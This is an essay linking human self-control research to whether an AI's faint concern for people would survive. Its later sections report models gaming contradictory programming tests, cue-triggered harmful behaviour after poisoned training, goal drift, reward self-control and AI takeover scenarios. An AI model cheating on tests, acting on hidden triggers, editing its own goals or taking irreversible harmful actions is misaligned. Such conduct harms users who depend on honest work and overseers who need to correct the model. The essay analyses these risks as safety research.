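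If suppressed fears rebound, they should get worse for more people than other fears do. The table shows how many of the 61 people found the fears they had practised suppressing worse afterwards, and how many found the other fears on their list worse.

| Change since before training | Suppressed fears | Other fears |
|---|---|---|
| More vivid just after training | 6 | 5 |
| More anxiety just after training | 15 | 15 |
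| More vivid three months later | 14 | 21 |

On average, suppressed events became less vivid and less upsetting than the others just after training. Mental health also improved more in the group that suppressed fears, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The people who were most anxious at the start improved the most, although they should have been at the greatest risk if suppression were dangerous.

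After three months, the suppressed fears were no longer less vivid than the other fears, and the two groups did not differ in overall mental health. People who had suppressed fears were still less depressed than before training, but the change in those who had suppressed neutral events was not significant. Mamat and Anderson also found that depression fell faster over the whole period in the group that suppressed fears, but this analysis worked for none of their other five measures.

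The experiment is good evidence that a few days of suppression does not make fears come back stronger, but weaker evidence of a lasting benefit. People could tell whether they were suppressing something that mattered to them, so those in the fear group may have expected to gain more. About four in five participants said they kept using suppression during the three months, and the researchers could not observe how. Only 11 people in the fear group had probable PTSD. Niczyporuk knew of no other experiment on how suppressing personally important thoughts affects mental health.

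### Suppressing a thought and suppressing a motive

None of this disproves the IFS claim, because a thought is not the same as a motive. Thinking of a white bear rarely involves wanting anything. The dieter's wish for ice cream can persist while she is thinking about her tax return, and seeing the tub may bring it back to mind at once. She may also act on the wish with hardly a thought, as people do when they eat in front of the television. Thinking about ice cream less often could therefore leave her wish for it as strong as ever.

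Suppression in self-control is also broader than what these experimenters study. Niczyporuk counts only attempts to deal with a thought when it is about to intrude or just after it has. Leaving the kitchen in advance would not count, although it keeps the dieter's attention away from the ice cream. A person can also overrule a motive without trying to stop thinking about it, as when she refuses the ice cream while looking straight at it.

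Mamat and Anderson came closest to studying a motive, since fear gives people a reason to avoid things. Suppression temporarily made the fears less intense, but the researchers did not observe whether anyone behaved differently, for instance by seeing a doctor they had been putting off. Experiments on forbidden thoughts may also tell us something about motives, because one theory of the rebound is that people notice the thought slipping through and infer that they must want to think it. *Taming the white bear* argues that people suppress a thought more easily when they allow themselves to have it. This is a little like an IFS therapist's experience with parts, but it might only mean that people dislike being told what not to think.

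An experiment with food could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would train one group of dieters to stop imagining ice cream and another to stop imagining something neutral. They would then count how often both groups thought about ice cream and measure how much they ate when given a bowl of it, once straight after training and again three months later. If the group trained on ice cream thought about it less but ate as much as the other group, suppression would have reduced the thought without weakening the motive. If they ate less at first but more than the other group three months later, that would give some support to the IFS therapists' view. A third group could spend the same time asking the urge what it was afraid of, to test whether this works better than suppression.

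## How far the human findings apply to AI systems

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, have argued about whether an AI that cared only slightly about people would spare them. Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions, but he objects to the more confident claim that such an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms. He measures kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He asks what fraction of an AI's subagents would be kind if we model the AI as an economy of these smaller agents, each with its own aims.

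Christiano thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on whatever weak creatures it lived alongside. Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way. A mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and evolution and training both put little pressure on a kindness that uses almost no resources. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and to seem kind. The counterargument he finds most persuasive is that evolution shaped humans mostly before they were clever, while developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever. If kindness is often a handicap during that training, it will eventually disappear.

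Soares grants that a trillionth of an AI's resources might give people an enjoyable future if the AI spent it in exactly the right way. He doubts that an AI that cared a little about people would care in that way. It might grant people's wishes, for example, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. He also doubts that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if they met an immature alien species, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. Likewise, an AI might not spend even a tiny budget on people's own preferences if it could spend it on something similar that it liked better.

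Christiano replies that someone who tries to help other creatures and finds that they hate the help will normally try something else. He argues that respecting people's wishes well enough to avoid killing them doesn't require a complete theory of what they would want on reflection. The exchange made Soares slightly more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive and warp them into something it preferred, instead of killing them.

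The exact fraction of its resources that an AI devotes to people matters. Earth intercepts a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured the Sun's whole output could leave Earth its sunlight by setting aside a billionth of that output for people. A trillionth would not be enough for that, though it would still provide nearly twenty times as much energy as people use today. Christiano puts the threshold in much the same place, since he thinks that at a billionth people would not have to die at all.

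Research on self-control can't show what form an AI's care would take. It is more useful for assessing an earlier step in the argument, which is that an AI that cares a little about something would spend a little of its resources on it. In the economic models of two selves, a motive with a trillionth of the weight could get a trillionth of the resources, nothing at all, or full control on very rare occasions.

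### Whether an AI contains anything that bargains

Christiano's economy of subagents resembles the value coalition that the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes in *Coalitional agency*. Ngo contrasts this coalition with an AI whose goals have merged into one simple aim that it pursues without limit. He assumes that an agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. He also assumes that the agent wants to make its goals more systematic, and that this desire bargains with the other goals over how they develop. In his account, outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements, but he assumes they don't dominate the agent's behaviour.

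Ngo acknowledges objections to all three assumptions. Researchers still disagree about whether whole AI systems understand their situation, so claiming that their parts do is even more speculative. He finds this plausible for parts that correspond to broad worldviews, but less so for smaller ones. Training may also change an AI's goals whether or not its parts agree to the change. And a later, more intelligent version of an agent would often want to break promises that an earlier version had made by mistake.

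He tentatively answers the last objection by arguing that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has no reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. This argument is close to Ainslie's recursive self-prediction and depends on the same condition, that the present choice actually influences later ones.

If Ngo is right, a weak motive can keep some influence by securing it early. Even a "dumb" subagent could keep influence over much more intelligent ones this way, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does. Keeping old promises also becomes easier as an agent grows richer and more capable.

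A critic of the subagent picture argues that most of an agent's partial models of what matters are inputs to one larger process and do not bargain. Nothing in a thermostat negotiates, even if someone describes it in several ways and calls reconciling those descriptions a negotiation. In the trolley problem, a person must decide whether to pull a lever that saves several people by killing one. She wants to save people and also wants not to kill anyone, but these two wishes don't agree to take turns controlling the lever. The number of subagents also depends partly on the observer, since anyone can call some of the numbers in a neural network an agent without affecting its training.

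Some of the human findings hold despite this objection. The interests in Ainslie's theory have no minds of their own either, and a cue can strengthen a motive whether or not the motive can bargain. The objection does apply to concessions, because giving something up in one place to gain something in another requires keeping track of what the other side does. If an AI's concern for people is only an input, it can't give way in exchange for a concession, but it also can't resist until a better one is offered.

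### Preferences that reverse with time

Bundling helps a weak motive only if the motive is stronger when the choice is far off. In an AI whose preferences did not reverse as a choice drew nearer, a weak motive would have no such advantage. If the AI's concern for people were too weak to affect today's choice, it would also be too weak to affect a plan for next year. The AI would not need to precommit, since it could expect to carry out its plans.

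Researchers have looked for human-like discounting in language models, the systems behind chatbots, with conflicting results. In the experiment for *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and another amount after a delay, and researchers worked out which later amount each model valued equally. A hyperbola closely fitted the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The larger the model, the better a hyperbola fitted its choices and the worse an exponential curve did. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that, for most of the models it covers, willingness to wait did not change consistently with the delay and the size of the later reward.

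Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that language models discounted delayed money three to eight times less steeply than people do. That patience may not reflect much understanding of time. They also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some versions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. In those cases, the small model they studied most closely still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options. The strongest models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

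A single sentence can also make a model look impatient. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. All seven were patient at first. In a new conversation, telling them that they were under pressure raised their discount rate 2.8-fold on average, though three models' rates did not change. The same sentence raised it 12.6-fold when the model had answered the questionnaire once before. This differs from the reversal that Ainslie describes, because no reward had come any closer. Ozer and Nti think the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer.

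Even if a model's choices clearly fit a hyperbolic discount curve, the model might be imitating people, since a model trained on a great deal of psychology can produce the curve without any inclination towards early rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but chose to wait when the earlier amount fell to 16 cents. When the researchers asked why, it described how humans value rewards and mentioned hyperbolic discounting.

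Both *Utility Engineering* and Ozer and Nti's questionnaire always offered the earlier sum immediately, so neither could detect a preference reversal. A better test would delay both rewards, as Ainslie did with his cheques, and use a new conversation for each choice. For now, there is little sign of a stable weakness for early rewards that a personal rule could help a model overcome. A more advanced AI might still have inconsistent preferences, since intelligence alone does not guarantee an exponential discount curve. It would then know that its later self would disagree with its plans, which would give it a reason to bind or rewrite that self.

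### Control that passes between motives

If an AI's concern for people never took control, it could affect only choices that made no difference to the AI's stronger aims. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied how easily a model's goal gives way to another in a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal. All four models drifted from their goal to some extent. When the instructions merely stated the profit goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. More emphatic instructions reduced the drift considerably, and with them the best model kept to its goal almost perfectly through a record about as long as a novel.

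Newer models drifted much less under the same kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted for 30 rounds, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across all the tests.

This inherited drift looks a little like a dieter's second lapse, because a record of past choices affects the next one. But the models had not made those choices themselves, and nothing suggests they had lost confidence in their ability to do better. A simpler explanation is that models become more prone to continue existing patterns as the record grows, as Arike and colleagues had found.

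Menon and colleagues also reversed the goal partway through some runs. The models then almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely, rather than giving the other goal a small share of the portfolio. But the researchers had told the models to pursue one goal at a time, so this result may not apply to motives that don't come from instructions.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), 175 people and five models chose their own goals in a potion-brewing game. Each decided 144 times which of six potions to attempt. People gradually explored different potions and learned how to make them, even though nobody paid them to. Most models either kept making one potion they had worked out or performed poorly, and repeated runs of the same model were very similar.

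In these experiments, models alternated between goals less than people did. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a weak tendency can still occasionally determine its answer, much as noisy valuations occasionally let a weaker motive prevail in Ainslie's theory. But developers can switch off most of this randomness, and an AI may check an important decision many times, which would also reduce the role of chance.

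### Motives that need reward or return with hunger

Hunger comes back however often a dieter overrules it, while Ainslie expects an interest that is never rewarded to die out. Neither happens to a language model in ordinary use, because that use does not change the numbers that store what it has learned. A weak concern for people would not fade from neglect, but it also would not grow stronger, so the model would have no reason to compromise its other aims for it.

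Further training can change a model's values. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on about 2,500 invented documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of how well it took animals' interests into account, while a second model, trained on compassionate answers to questions, scored 40 per cent. After 5,000 examples of unrelated training, the first model's score had fallen to 52.2 per cent and the second's had risen to 51.7 per cent, so the first had lost almost all of its lead.

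Although the documents about animals never mentioned humans, they also made the model more compassionate towards humans than a comparison model trained on documents about urban density. The difference persisted after a round of ordinary training.

The subject of the later training seems to matter more than whether the model has occasion to use the value. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a compassionate model that scored 60 per cent. Training it on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness reduced its score to 36 per cent, whereas training it on 5,000 programming examples left it at 65 per cent, which was not a significant change. Programming tasks rarely reward compassion for animals, so a lack of reward can't explain why only the helpfulness training lowered the score.

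Helpfulness training may teach a model not to raise moral concerns that users have not asked about, and it may make the model's answers less thorough in general. On a broader test of moral reasoning in English, the model trained for helpfulness scored 46 per cent and the one trained on programming scored 72 per cent. Compassion could therefore have remained but shown up less often in the model's answers.

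*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) gives some reason to think that a value's origin affects how long it lasts. It calls models elastic because, after developers train them to behave differently, further training easily pulls them back towards what they learned from the much larger body of text they were first trained on. If so, a concern for people that a model picked up from that text should be harder to remove than one that developers added with a few thousand examples. The text also contains people's indifference and cruelty, and any of that the model picked up should be harder to remove too.

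### Cues that trigger a motive

Even a strong concern for people might never influence what an AI does without a cue to trigger it. Language models do have tendencies that depend on cues. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions. But when the user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

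Dubiński and colleagues also trained models to write insecure computer code, then tried to correct them with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. The models appeared safe in standard tests, but some still misbehaved when asked to answer in a format that resembled code. Similarly, the Orthodox smokers would have seemed free of their habit if they had been tested only on the Sabbath, when their cravings were low.

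Behaviour that developers have trained away can also return after more training. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cheat by following hints that pointed to wrong answers, then compared ways of removing the habit. They call the removal "suppression", but it changes the model itself, whereas a dieter's suppression diverts her attention for a while. The table shows how often a misleading hint made the model switch from a correct answer to the wrong one.

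| How the researchers removed the cheating | Straight afterwards | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 new examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of honest answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| Rewards, plus practice at recovering from half-finished cheating | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The cheating did not come back in a more extreme form after the researchers removed it, although Internal Family Systems therapists believe that an overruled part does. The rate had been 70.3 per cent before the removal, and even new examples of cheating brought back only about half of that. After unrelated training, it remained well below the 26.1 per cent of the original model, which had never learned to cheat. In a smaller model, the rate after unrelated training was only about 4 or 5 per cent with all three methods. The results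 show that developers can make a weak motive much less likely to return, which would be bad if the motive were a concern for people.

A cue can bring out good behaviour as well. In Ozer and Nti's second experiment, models wrote short programs to a written specification, but one test for each program contradicted the specification, so an honest program could not pass every test. Two of Anthropic's Claude models never cheated, while five models from other companies cheated in 65 to 100 per cent of their attempts. Ozer and Nti then told the models, in one added sentence, that the specification took priority and that they could report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in the next 280 attempts.

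Making the harm visible can similarly activate a person's dormant concern for others. But these models had not avoided the relevant information, since their reasoning showed that they recognised the conflict in 97 per cent of cheating cases. The new sentence may have just clarified what the user wanted, without bringing out any hidden wish to be honest.

The same study shows why asking a model about its values isn't enough to predict what it will do. GPT-5.6 refused to take a shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but cheated in 86 per cent of the programming attempts. A model might likewise say that it cares about people, and mean it to whatever extent a model can, without that concern determining its actions.

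### The power to edit one's own motives

A dieter can resist her wish for ice cream but can't delete it. An agent that could edit its own motives might remove a weak one permanently. But if the weak motive briefly controlled its behavior, the agent might instead make that motive permanent. Studies of people offer little evidence about which would happen, because no person has ever had this choice.

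Developers, rather than the models themselves, do most of the editing of today's models. For example, Rios-Sialer and colleagues made a model favour long-term options more by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which increased the relative odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold. But developers increasingly train models on the models' own evaluations of their work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that this gives models potential control over their own rewards. Ngo suggests that future systems could also influence their training by choosing the data, behaving in ways that steer how the training changes them, or persuading people to alter the training.

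A system that could freely revise itself would usually have a reason to keep its goals, because a version with different goals would no longer pursue the present ones. That reason protects the coalition of motives as a whole, but not necessarily each motive in it. A faint concern for people could be enough to block its own removal if every change needed the support of all the motives, but if the strongest motive alone could decide, the concern would survive only if removing it were more trouble than it was worth.

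Removing a motive that takes a trillionth of the AI's resources would free only a trillionth for the other motives, which might be too little to get it removed. But Ngo's second assumption gives another reason to remove it, because an agent that wants its goals to be systematic may dislike a small exception with complicated conditions, however few resources it takes. If this preference is strong enough, Ngo expects the coalition to collapse into a single aim.

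Even a motive that no one removes may change as the AI learns. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven. If he becomes convinced that neither souls nor heaven exist, he can drop the goal or replace it with something similar, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. An AI might likewise have to reinterpret its concern for people when its ideas of a person and a preference change. Soares's doubt about the form of an AI's care would then apply to every revision, even if the care started out in the right form.

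### Which human motive a faint concern resembles

An AI's faint concern for people could be steady, like someone's wish to keep to a diet, which is there every evening but always slightly weaker than the wish for ice cream. Or it could be like a craving that is absent for weeks and then irresistible. Christiano describes the steady kind, a tiny kindness that would be enough for a trivial effort on behalf of a weaker species but not for a big sacrifice. An AI with such a concern would spare people when that required little sacrifice and not otherwise, so their safety would depend on what else the AI could do with the resources they needed.

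Human kindness, Christiano's only example, depends partly on being prompted, since people often avoid the information and requests that would arouse it. Part of what humanity spends on the weak therefore depends on reminders. An AI with the same disposition might spend much less if it worked mostly with other machines and rarely encountered a person in need. It might also learn to avoid the reminders.

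The experiments on language models don't settle whether an AI's weak motives would come and go like cravings or stay steady. The harmful tendencies that Dubiński and colleagues trained into models behaved like cravings, since they were absent from ordinary conversation and appeared when something resembled the training. Compassion for animals looked steadier, rising or falling with each round of training. But the situations in the compassion test involve animals, so the test itself supplies much of the cue. A better test would give a model a long task in which harm to animals was a side effect that nobody mentioned, and count how often the model considered it.

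People would generally be safer with an AI whose concern for them was steady than with one whose concern was strong but rare, provided that the steady concern was strong enough to outweigh what the AI would give up by sparing them. They need food and air all the time, and a concern that is overwhelming once a year does not help them on the other days. A rare but strong concern could still be valuable if it led the AI to make one large, lasting decision, such as setting aside a planet for people.

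### One turn in control and an irreversible act

If an AI acts on a concern for people on 10 per cent of occasions, and the occasions are independent, it has a 95.8 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of doing so at least once in 30 occasions, and does so three times on average. But acting on that concern three times can't undo what the AI did on the other 27 occasions. If its stronger aims would lead it to do something that kills everyone, such as covering the Earth with factories, acting on them once is enough.

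The table shows the chance that people survive all 30 occasions if the stronger aims do this at the first opportunity. In the middle column, the concern needs only one turn in control to rule the act out for good. In the last column, it can prevent the act only while it is in control.

| Occasion on which the act first becomes possible | The concern can bind later choices | The concern cannot bind later choices |
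|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 10th | 65.1% | 1 in 10²¹ |
| 20th | 87.8% | 1 in 10¹¹ |
| 30th | 95.8% | 10% |

One turn is therefore enough only if it can bind later choices and comes before the stronger aims can act. The results in the middle column also depend on the stronger aims not using their own turns to bind the AI first. If whichever motive controls the first occasion can rewrite the AI permanently, the concern for people wins 10 per cent of the time, however many occasions follow.

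The occasions may not be independent either. If the concern needs a cue and the AI's surroundings either provide that cue throughout or never do, the chance of the concern ever getting a turn could be as low as 10 per cent. Running 30 copies of the AI might not help, because Molinaro and colleagues found repeated runs of the same model to be similar. Copies could even make things worse, because a single copy in which the stronger aims had control could take the irreversible action for all of them.

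The same calculation is more worrying when the rare motive is harmful, because such a motive can cause destruction in a single turn, without being able to bind later turns. After training on poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 8.7 per cent of messages about a boring fishing trip. At that rate, 30 such messages would produce at least one harmful answer about 93 per cent of the time.

A concern that rarely controls what an AI does might do the most good if, when it does, it leads the AI to warn people. Ngo suggests that a subagent which sided with humans could gain influence over the others just because it could easily report them, even if it never did. The AI can't easily take back a warning, and the people who receive it can restrict what the AI does next, even if this conflicts with its stronger aims. Something similar happened on a small scale in Ozer and Nti's programming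 tasks. The model Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 attempts, but in 70 of those it clearly explained the conflict to the user and asked for a correction to the test. Whatever made the model open about the problem was too weak to stop the cheating, but it gave the user a chance to fix the problem. If the act were irreversible, the warning would have to come early enough for people to stop the AI.
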